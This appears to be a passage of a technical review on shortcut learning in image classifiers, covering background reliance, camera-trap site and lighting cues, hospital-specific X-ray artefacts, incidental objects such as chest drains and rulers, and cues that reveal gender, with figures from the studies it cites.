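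The reverse was far more common. For about 35% of the test images, the network trained on ImageNet-9 classified the whole photograph correctly but misclassified the object when it was pasted onto a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needs the original backgrounds to classify these images. The 35% is probably an overestimate, because the count has no same-class control. Pasting an object onto a background from its own class already lowers this network's accuracy by 12 points, so the pasting itself probably caused some of the errors.

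### Why better classifiers can use backgrounds more and need them less

Among the networks trained on all of ImageNet, the more accurate ones were also better at guessing the class from the background alone. The least accurate of the five, at 67.9% on ImageNet, got 15.7% of background-only images right, and the most accurate, at 80.0%, got 20.6%. One might expect such networks to suffer more when the background changes. Instead, accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 56.1% to 77.6%, and the gap narrowed from 13.6 points to 7.8. (The trend isn't smooth. ResNet-50 was in the middle for accuracy and had the smallest gap, 6.0.)

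Both can happen because a better network extracts more from the object and the background alike, and its answer depends on which cue is more reliable. Suppose two classifiers tell cows from camels by weighing shape and ground by their log-odds, so that each follows the more reliable cue when the two disagree. The weaker classifier identifies the animal correctly 80% of the time from its shape and 85% of the time from the ground, so it follows the ground. The stronger one is correct 97% of the time from shape and 90% of the time from the ground, so it follows the shape.

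| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground alone | 85% | 90% |
| Both cues, usual link | 85% | 97% |
| Both cues, ground unrelated to animal | 50% | 97% |
| Loss when the link is broken | 35 points | 0 points |

The stronger classifier is better at using the background, yet loses no accuracy when the background is uninformative. In real networks, the strength of the evidence varies from image to image, so the gap shrinks but does not disappear. Such a network has learned more about backgrounds, but they determine fewer of its answers, so whether it "depends on" them less is partly a matter of definition.

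### Tests on real photographs

Pasted images can be unrealistic in ways that subtraction can't correct. For example, a dog may float in mid-air or be as big as a house. Photographs of real but unusual scenes avoid this problem, but they make it harder to change only the background.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. The instructions randomly specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. A blender was therefore about as likely to appear in a bedroom as in a kitchen. The researchers discarded about 48% of the images, many of them photographs of screens by workers who didn't own the object, and kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object. They released no matching training set, so a network cannot learn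 patterns peculiar to this collection by training on images gathered the same way.

Six networks trained on ImageNet, published between 2012 and 2018, performed 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The drop can't be attributed to backgrounds alone, because ObjectNet also varies rotation and camera angle, and an upside-down chair is hard to recognise in any room. Some correlations also remain in the dataset. Barbu and colleagues note that people tend to hold certain objects while photographing them, and that some classes have typical colours. Every scene is indoors, so no object is as far from its usual surroundings as a cow on a beach.

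Later results suggest that framing strongly affects accuracy on ObjectNet. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, used an object detector to crop each photograph tightly around the object. This raised the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from 25.7% to 39.3%. Cropping to the middle of the photograph, without locating the object, raised it to 37.5%. ObjectNet's objects are mostly centred, so the middle crop also enlarges them and removes part of the background. The tight crop removes more of the background but raises accuracy by less than 2 additional points.

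*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs that show a suspected cue without the object. A classifier that ignores the cue should give these pictures a much lower score for the class than photographs of the object. All the networks trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet were heavily influenced by such cues. Networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet were influenced less, but still depended considerably on the cues for several classes. These photographs have no pasted edges, but without the object in them, they can't show whether a classifier would follow the cue when the object is also visible.

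### CounterAnimal

Vision-language models learn from images paired with captions instead of class labels. CLIP, the best known, turns each image and caption into a vector, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "A photo of a flamingo" and picks the closest match. CLIP did much better than ImageNet-trained networks on several tests with changed conditions, which raised hopes that training on captions had solved the problem.

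Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that the earlier tests were based on the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, and that a model with different training data may have different weaknesses. They built a test called CounterAnimal based on CLIP's weaknesses. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs per species from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the rest. If its accuracy for a species varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they kept the background where it did best and the one where it did worst. CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on "common" backgrounds and 5,926 on "rare" ones. That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky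 but 41.8% in trees.

The next table compares several models. The figures for SigLIP2, a more recent vision-language model, come from Janouskova and colleagues, and the others come from Wang and colleagues. The last column is the error rate on rare backgrounds divided by the rate on common ones.

| Model | Common | Rare | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CLIP used to choose the photographs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
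| Larger CLIP, OpenAI's training data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| Larger CLIP, filtered training data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| Large ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 92.0% | 82.4% | 9.5 | 2.2 |

Bigger and better models make fewer mistakes on both halves of the test, which helps users. The drop in accuracy from common to rare backgrounds also shrinks, but the error ratio barely changes. Each model is still roughly twice as likely to misclassify a photograph with a rare background as one with a common background.

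The 30-point drop in the top row overstates the problem, because the researchers chose the photographs using that model's errors. Comparing the best and worst of several backgrounds also inflates the drop by chance, especially where there are few photographs of each. CLIP models of the same size trained on other data dropped by 22 to 24 points. For this reason, Wang and colleagues left the size and training data of the model used to choose the photographs out of their analysis of scale.

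A harder objection is that the animals themselves may differ between the two halves. A vulture has its wings spread in the sky but may be hunched among the branches in a tree. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out the animals and replacing everything else with grey. If backgrounds explained the whole drop, this should have eliminated it, but for a larger CLIP it fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. The researchers had several possible cut-outs for each photograph and chose the one that best matched the true label, which a deployed system couldn't do. However, a method that chose without the label left almost the same drop, 8.8 points.

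So backgrounds account for about 6 of the 15 points, and the rest probably reflects harder pictures. Janouskova and colleagues also found that most of the drop remained when SigLIP2 saw only a tight crop around the animal. It went from 9.5 points to 7.9, though a rectangular crop still includes some background. Part of the doubling in the table's error ratios would therefore occur on any background. CounterAnimal is good evidence that vision-language models use backgrounds, but its raw drop is a poor estimate of how much.

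### Do captions help?

Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained networks generally lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP models did. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite order. CLIP was less easily misled than simpler linear classifiers when models had to separate real members of an ImageNet class from images that contain only a misleading cue. The results are compatible because CounterAnimal is based on a CLIP model's mistakes, while the 2025 test includes 50 artefacts already known from ImageNet. A test built from one kind of model's errors tends to favour the other kind, so neither result shows which is more robust in general.

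Captions might not help much because they rarely indicate which part of the picture they describe. If most polar bears in the training images are on snow, moving the image vectors closer to the words "polar bear" also associates snow with those words. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified linear CLIP with one feature for the object and one for the background. If the background is almost always the usual one, and its feature is stronger and less variable than the object's, the trained model makes large errors when the background is unusual.

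In the ColoredCOCO images, each of nine classes had its own background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, further training CLIP on these images with its usual image-caption method gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary training with labels. Captions that named the background colour as well as the object didn't help either.

Larger models and better-filtered training data both reduced the drop on CounterAnimal. With training data held constant, going from a medium-sized CLIP to the largest cut the drop from 20.0 points to 10.6. Increasing the training set from about 400 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs without better filtering barely changed it (20.9 to 20.0 points for the medium-sized model), presumably because the added web images also tend to show animals in their usual settings, such as polar bears on snow. With a carefully filtered set of similar size, the same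 model dropped by 14.4 points. By error ratio, the larger models again look no better, although Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under another adjustment for overall accuracy.

### Current vision-language models

Accuracy on the older tests has clearly improved. Rubinstein and colleagues report that a larger CLIP labels 91.9% of ImageNet-9's random-background images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the best network in the 2020 study. Rubinstein and colleagues don't give CLIP's accuracy on same-class backgrounds, but it can't exceed 100%, so the background gap is at most 8.1 points, less than the 13 to 22 points that Xiao and colleagues measured for networks trained on the larger nine-class set.

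A comparison by Janouskova and colleagues suggests that a model's reliance on backgrounds depends heavily on whether it has trained on data that ties them to the objects. They used Spawrious, a synthetic collection in which each breed of dog appears against one type of background in training and another in testing. A ConvNeXt that they trained further on the collection got 37.9% right, while SigLIP2, which they used without further training, got 95.3%. The exact difference means little, because the models also differ in size and original training, and the ConvNeXt's accuracy varied a lot between stages of its training. But together with the ColoredCOCO result, the comparison suggests that adapting a robust general model to a small, biased collection can bring the shortcut back.

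Tight crops that removed the background lowered SigLIP2's score by 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the surroundings often help to identify the object.

There is less evidence about multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text. Wang and colleagues tested two models from 2023 on CounterAnimal, giving them 20 possible answers instead of 1,000. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on common backgrounds to 39.7% on rare ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. These models combine a CLIP-style image encoder with a language model, so some weakness to backgrounds is unsurprising. But both were so inaccurate even on common backgrounds that their results are weak evidence about the far stronger systems of 2026.

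### When the scene is a little wrong or very wrong

Most tests compare a fitting background with an unfitting one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested backgrounds that fit the object to varying degrees. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled in the scenes with an image-repair model, and a person checked the results. They then pasted in objects from 918 classes and tested 35 image classifiers on about 950,000 combinations.

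To measure how far an object is from a scene, they compared its class with the class of the object that had originally been there. A classifier's final layer stores a list of weights for each class, which acts as a kind of prototype. If u_i and u_j are the lists for two classes, the distance between them is one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists:

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

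The researchers put the results from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For a scene that originally contained a jacamar, a tropical bird, other birds rank near the top and televisions rank far down.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models. It was 9 to 19 points lower on the 25 furthest classes than on the 25 nearest, depending on the model, and the average drop was 14.5 points. The one CLIP model in the study showed the same decline. The study included no multimodal language models.

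Pasting artefacts alone don't explain the decline. None of 18 properties, such as the object's size, position and outline, had a correlation with distance above 0.027. Adjusting for how hard each cut-out and scene was, as well as for size and position, reduced the average loss to 9.9 points, but the decline remained in every model. In a separate sample, adding measurements of the visible edge around each object made almost no difference.

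How distance is measured matters more. Accuracy declined similarly when Bersch and colleagues measured distance using new classifiers built on other networks' features. But when they used WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose again at the greatest distances. Measuring visual similarity between images directly also produced a U-shaped curve. These results don't show that recognition gets steadily worse as a scene becomes less plausible to a person, which the study didn't test.

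The likely explanation is how classifiers score classes. The final layer multiplies each class's weights by the image's features. If the forest behind a jacamar pushes those features towards "jacamar", it also raises the score of every class with similar weights, such as other birds, but has little or no such effect on the score for "television". Distances based on the final layer's weights reflect this effect directly, while a hierarchy of word meanings does so only loosely.

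Accuracy tended to fall with distance on 184 of 260 backgrounds but to rise on the other 76. Natural scenes were more likely to interfere with unrelated objects, while rooms, roads and other man-made settings more often had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations because they look more alike, but they didn't test this.

Recent classifiers still get information from scenes with the object removed. Six representative models, choosing from 1,000 classes, named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs.

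Bersch and colleagues examined recognition errors in one vision transformer, a network that combines information from patches of an image into a summary, which determines the answer. They read off which class each patch indicated. In some of the errors, many patches indicated the correct class but the summary produced another. The correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. The researchers tested a rule that switched to the second-ranked class when the top two were close and the patches supporting the second formed a tighter cluster. It corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule. However, most of the fall in accuracy with distance came from images in which few patches indicated the correct class.

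## Locations, lighting and cameras

Tests such as ImageNet-9 change the scene behind an object, but the lighting and the camera also affect how a photograph looks, including the object itself. These effects are easiest to study where one device takes thousands of pictures in one place. Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one spot and take a picture when something warm or moving passes. All the pictures from one trap share the same tree trunks, viewing angle and lens, so a network can learn to recognise the trap.

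Recognising the camera trap helps a classifier identify the species because the mix of animals differs from trap to trap. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 546 traps and reports that the two most common species at a trap supply about 71% of its images on average. The site can therefore be better evidence than an unclear shape. If raccoons are ten times as common as coyotes at a trap by a stream, "raccoon" is the better answer for a blurred animal there, even if its shape slightly favours a coyote. The same answer will often be wrong at a new trap where coyotes outnumber raccoons.

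### Why cropping doesn't remove the light

Before any processing, a camera records roughly this value for each pixel in each colour channel c:

pixel_c = exposure × light_c × reflectance_c

The colour a camera records depends on both the reflectance of the fur or leaf and the light falling on it. If a patch of brown fur reflects 30% of red light and 15% of blue, its red-to-blue ratio is 2.0. Evening sun that multiplies red by 1.2 and blue by 0.7 raises the recorded ratio to 3.4. The same light multiplies the ratio of every other pixel by 1.7. Cropping tightly around the animal removes the grass but not this factor, which a network can estimate from the average colour of the remaining pixels.

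Weather and time of day also change contrast. A low sun casts long, hard shadows, while cloud softens them. Automatic exposure evens out overall brightness but not colour or shadows, and in poor light it often adds blur or grain.

The type of flash makes the biggest difference. An infrared flash produces a grey picture, whereas a white flash produces a colour picture of a bright animal against dark surroundings. At a trap with an infrared flash, nearly all pictures of opossums will be grey because opossums are active at night, and nearly all pictures of squirrels will be in colour. A network could therefore use the absence of colour as evidence for an opossum. That would work at most other infrared traps but fail at one with a white flash.

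Developers can rescale the colours in each picture to the same average, but this also removes some of the real colour that helps distinguish a red squirrel from a grey one.

### The Caltech camera traps

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the camera trap. They used 57,868 images from 20 traps in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They reserved nine randomly chosen traps for testing and used one to help decide when to stop training. For the other ten, they trained on pictures from even-numbered days and tested on pictures from odd-numbered days, so that both sets covered the same seasons. The classifier was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet.

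| Error rate | Traps used in training | New traps | New ÷ training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 2.2 |
| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 2.4 |
| Cropped animals, most confident frame of each sequence | 7.06% | 15.77% | 2.2 |

Cropping the images to the animal cut errors by about half at both familiar and new camera traps, though some of that benefit came from enlarging the animal. Even after cropping, the error rate at new traps was more than double the rate at familiar ones, which suggests that the surrounding scenery did not cause all the extra errors.

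Several things could explain the remaining gap. A rectangular crop includes strips of background around the animal. The light, flash and sensor affect the animal's own pixels. Beery and colleagues randomly distorted the colours during training, which should weaken a simple colour cast as a cue but can't turn an infrared picture into a white-flash one. A trap's height and angle determine whether it mostly photographs flanks or backs, and the same animals may return to it many times. In one failure at a new trap, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84. An unfamiliar pose is a new condition rather than a misleading cue, so the gap doesn't measure shortcuts alone, and the experiment can't show how much of it comes from shortcuts and how much from new conditions.

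A larger share of difficult species probably doesn't explain why the network did worse at the new traps, because Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. But each trap had its own mix, and comparing the pooled totals doesn't rule out that the network had learned which animals to expect at which trap.

Adding more pictures from the same camera traps improved accuracy at new traps only slightly. In experiments with cropped images, accuracy at new traps was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training trap, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. It was also stable between two and ten training traps, although the researchers expected a much larger number of traps to narrow the gap between training traps and new ones. They estimated that reaching the same error rate at new traps as at the training traps would take 20 times as many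 examples, 10,000 instead of 500. The estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points.

Detecting animals transferred to new camera traps much better than identifying their species did. The detectors' average precision, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, fell only from about 77% at familiar traps to about 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident frame of each sequence, it was about 85% at both familiar and new traps. This is probably because the site helps a network guess the species but is much less useful for guessing where the animal is in the frame.

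Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, took advantage of this difference. Their pipeline uses one general detector to find animals anywhere in the world, then passes the crops to a classifier trained for each project. The detector did very well on snowy pictures from Idaho, although its camera-trap training images contained no snow. It sometimes mistook branches and rocks for animals. Such two-stage systems are now common, but the crops their classifiers receive still show the effects of the lighting and the camera.

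### Newer models at new sites

The gap on the Caltech images has narrowed but not closed. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained and tested several newer models on crops from this collection. The most accurate was WildCLIP, an adaptation of the vision-language model CLIP to camera traps. Its error was 8.3% at the training traps and 15.5% at new ones, compared with 8.1% and 19.6% for the 2018 network. The comparison is approximate because the 2026 study filtered the images differently.

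Accuracy in an entirely new region can be far lower, partly because the species change too. In *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019), a baseline network correctly classified only 27.6% of images from Idaho. Its camera-trap training images came from the Southwest and included no moose, elk or wolves, though it was also trained on ordinary photographs of Idaho's species.

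Santamaria and colleagues trained a small add-on to CLIP on pictures from the Serengeti. It reached 84.8% accuracy there but 16.2% on pictures from new camera traps in the Caltech test, which also show different species. CLIP before this training is a more informative baseline. It scored 34.7% on the same American pictures, so training on African images more than halved its accuracy there. The model may have learned to rely on the savanna's light and scenery, or it may have lost some of its ability to recognise American species.

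Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, reports much better results within one country. He adapted an openly available classifier to 28 classes of British animals. On held-out crops from his own archive, it scored 0.991 on macro-F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and counts every class equally. On 20,212 images collected separately by a citizen-science project, the full system was right 88.8% of the time. The second figure also includes the detector's mistakes, such as missed animals and false alarms in empty frames, so new sites don't explain the whole difference. A version built on a newer base model reached 90.6%. For comparison, Fergus cites an earlier study of Canadian parks in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones.

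It is hard to keep training and test sites apart. Fergus grouped near-identical pictures so that no group fell on both sides of the split, but 16–18% of the held-out images still shared a camera view with a training image. He also found that 1,039 of the citizen-science images were exact copies of pictures in his archive, and removed every sequence that contained one. Training on a tenth of the crops gave about the same accuracy on the separate images as training on all the crops. This fits the Caltech finding that more pictures from the same places help little at other places.

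Conditions also change at a camera trap that never moves, as leaves fall, grass grows and animals migrate. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model trained on biological images, at 546 traps without training it on images from those traps. It exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 traps but scored between 50% and 80% at 162 others. They then divided each trap's pictures into periods of about a month, trained on all the periods so far and tested on the next one. The table shows average accuracy at 20 traps chosen to cover easy and hard sites.

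| Training on the trap's own images | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.8% |
| Past periods, ordinary training | 53.2% |
| Past periods, few weights changed and rare species given more weight | 82.2% |
| All periods, with the same improved method | 90.4% |

The last two rows suggest that changes over time lower scores by up to 8 points, though training on all periods also provides more pictures. Changing scenery can't fully explain why ordinary training did so badly, because at 214 of the 546 traps it was worse than no training even when it covered all periods. Jeon and colleagues attribute this largely to the shortage of pictures of rare species. Their measure of change over time counts only the mix of species, so it can't show how much light and vegetation contribute.

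### The tank story

The best-known anecdote about lighting as a cue is about a neural network for spotting tanks, and it is probably a legend. In Fraser's (1998) version, the Pentagon's network passes its first test but fails on new photographs, because all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without tanks on a sunny day.

Other versions differ in the details. *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an email from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who says the story comes from him. In his account, the tanks were in the sunny picture. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), a collection of versions, includes one in which the difference comes from how someone developed two rolls of film, not from the weather.

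There is no known record of an experiment in which a network learned the weather instead of the tanks, though the story may be based on real research on recognising tanks. Fredkin recalls a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker presented a network trained to detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Even if his memory is accurate, he was guessing about somebody else's network, and he mentions no test of the guess.

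### Planted light and camera cues

The mechanism in the story is real, and researchers can produce it on purpose. Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, added four kinds of artificial cue to training images, each imitating a mistake in data collection:

- Dust: a few obstructed pixels, as if there were dirt on the lens while someone photographed one class.
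- Hue: a slight colour change over the whole image, as if one class dated from the morning and another from the evening.
- Lens: a change around the border, as from different zoom or exposure settings.
- Sensor: a faint colour pattern, as from a different or faulty camera.

Each class had its own variant of the cue. The researchers trained the same convolutional network on every version and measured its accuracy on separate images. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The X-ray set has three classes, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

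| Planted cue | COVID-19 X-rays | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.7% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 68.4% |
| Dust | 35.8% | 88.1% | 78.5% | 54.5% |
| Hue | 34.1% | 47.5% | 47.9% | 35.4% |
| Lens | 35.0% | 84.2% | 48.2% | 30.1% |
| Sensor | 33.7% | 40.4% | 51.1% | 38.4% |

Hue and sensor cues, which cover the whole frame, lowered accuracy by at least 30 points on every dataset. Dust and lens cues did little or no harm on ImageNette, possibly because the network had already been trained on general photographs and could easily recognise the objects. It had no such advantage on the X-rays, where all four cues reduced it to guessing. Müller and colleagues also conclude that the cues have the strongest effect when the real task is hard.

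These are worst cases, because every training image carried a cue that matched its class perfectly. Müller and colleagues wanted the damage to be severe so that scraped pictures would be useless for training. In a test with photographs of ten used-car models, a sensor pattern that people could hardly see cut accuracy from 94.8% to 15.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. A pattern can therefore be a strong cue for a network even if people inspecting the pictures wouldn't notice it.

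### Hospitals and scanners

A hospital resembles a camera trap in that it takes thousands of pictures with a few machines and has its own mix of patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

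A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because it could use the difference between the hospitals.

About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A score based only on the hospital has two values, so its AUC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they ranked the test images by hospital alone.

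To test whether the network used a patient's hospital as a cue for pneumonia, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
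| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the matched test, while its results in Indiana were lower than when the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each of its figures is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. The matched results are much more precise, and they rise as the rates become unequal in either direction, as one would expect if the network was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

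A separate network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal token in the corner of the X-ray was a strong cue, but covering it would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average. Differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images could affect the whole X-ray, much as lighting affects a whole photograph.

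Training and testing in a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers discovered the difference in equipment only when they looked through the images afterwards.

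DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many developers of early COVID-19 classifiers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and over 112,000 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks trained on the Spanish data, where both classes came from the same region, and tested on the first dataset.

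DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to test particular cues. In one pair, a COVID-negative and a COVID-positive image, they swapped the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

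Keeping only the lungs in a chest X-ray would remove the markers and the shoulders, but not differences in exposure or processing within the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an earlier study by Bassi and Attux, who isolated the lungs before classification and still found signs of dataset bias.

Even the half of the performance that carried over to new hospitals was not all due to signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patient positioning in the Spanish data. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back, in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If such a feature correlates with the diagnosis in both the training hospitals and the new ones, a shortcut that uses it will work in both.

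## Face masks and other incidental objects

Some environmental cues are separate objects, like the metal token in a chest X-ray. Unlike a background or a colour cast, such an object takes up a small, definite part of the picture, so people can usually spot it once they know to look. Developers can often keep such objects out of new recordings, for example by moving a ruler aside or asking a speaker to take off a face mask.

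Many objects predict a label because people use them together with the target. *SpurLens*, a 2025 method for finding misleading cues in multimodal language models, pairs rackets with balls and snorkels with buoys. Other objects are in the picture because someone has already identified the target and responded to it. A chest drain, for example, may be in an image because a doctor has diagnosed and treated a collapsed lung.

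### Drains, pacemakers and rulers

A chest drain is a tube that lets out the air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A classifier that detects drains will find many of the collapsed lungs in a hospital's archive, but only those that doctors already know about. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with pneumothorax have a drain, as do 9 of 900 patients without pneumothorax. A score based only on the drain then has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.01)/2, or about 0.80. Among patients without drains, who include those still waiting for a diagnosis, every score is the same, so the AUC is 0.5.

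Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the correlation between the two wouldn't be spurious under a purely causal definition. A definition based on the developer's aim works better here, because a drain is good evidence when counting past cases in an archive but useless for finding new ones.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier studies in which classifiers used chest drains and surgical skin markings as shortcuts. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, measured the effect by training the same kind of convolutional network on sets of images in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases included a given object. They then tested each network on a matched set, which had the same link between object and diagnosis as its training set,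 and on a balanced set, where the object gave no information about the diagnosis. The table shows the AUC on the matched set, then on the balanced one.

| Diagnosis and object | 100% of positives | 75% of positives | 50% of positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.98 → 0.58 | 0.80 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 0.98 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
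| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.98 → 0.70 | 0.86 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

When every positive case had the object, the networks were nearly perfect on the matched test and poor on the balanced one. In the 75% columns, where the link between object and diagnosis was moderate, the networks did about as well on the balanced test as those trained on balanced data, with differences of at most 0.03. But the matched test overstated their AUC by 0.09 for pacemakers and 0.14 for drains.

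A drop in AUC doesn't prove that the network used the pacemaker itself. As Weng and colleagues point out, patients with pacemakers might also have more text markers on their X-rays. But when the researchers digitally added or removed pacemakers, the most biased network's confidence changed by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.12 for the network trained on balanced data. Adding a drain raised the most biased network's confidence by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Perhaps the editing left traces of the drain, or the network also used other signs of treatment.

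A hospital X-ray can contain many incidental objects. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) audits a pneumothorax classifier and treats catheters, wires, ECG electrodes, surgical clips, drains and pacemakers as possible spurious cues.

In skin images, the object often reflects a doctor's suspicion instead of a treatment. A dermatologist is more likely to measure a mole, or to draw on the skin around it before surgery, if the mole looks worrying. A classifier that relies on the ruler or the ink therefore partly reproduces the doctor's judgement, and it loses those cues when patients photograph their own skin. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) lists surgical markings, plasters, rulers and camera reflections as known shortcuts in a widely used collection of skin images.

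Rane and colleagues also added an artificial microscope-lens artefact to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in this collection. As that proportion increased, the trained networks relied more on the artefact, and its share of the importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% by the researchers' measure. The network trained without the artefact still detected it in its early layers but filtered it out in later ones, which shows that a network can detect an object without using it to decide. In a network trained with the artefact in 40% of melanoma images, it remained influential up to the output.

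### What surrounds a person

Objects and scenes can also reveal information about the people in a photograph. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to predict whether annotators had labelled a person male or female in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. The labels describe how the person looked to others, not how they identified. The researchers hid different parts of the images and trained and tested a separate network on each version. They also trained simpler models on lists of objects and on average colours.

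| Information available, COCO | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Whole photograph | 0.934 |
| Person only, on black | 0.927 |
| Scene, with the person's silhouette blanked out | 0.796 |
| List of the objects present | 0.754 |
| Person's silhouette only | 0.748 |
| Scene, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| Position and size of that rectangle only | 0.580 |
| Average red, green and blue values | 0.580 |

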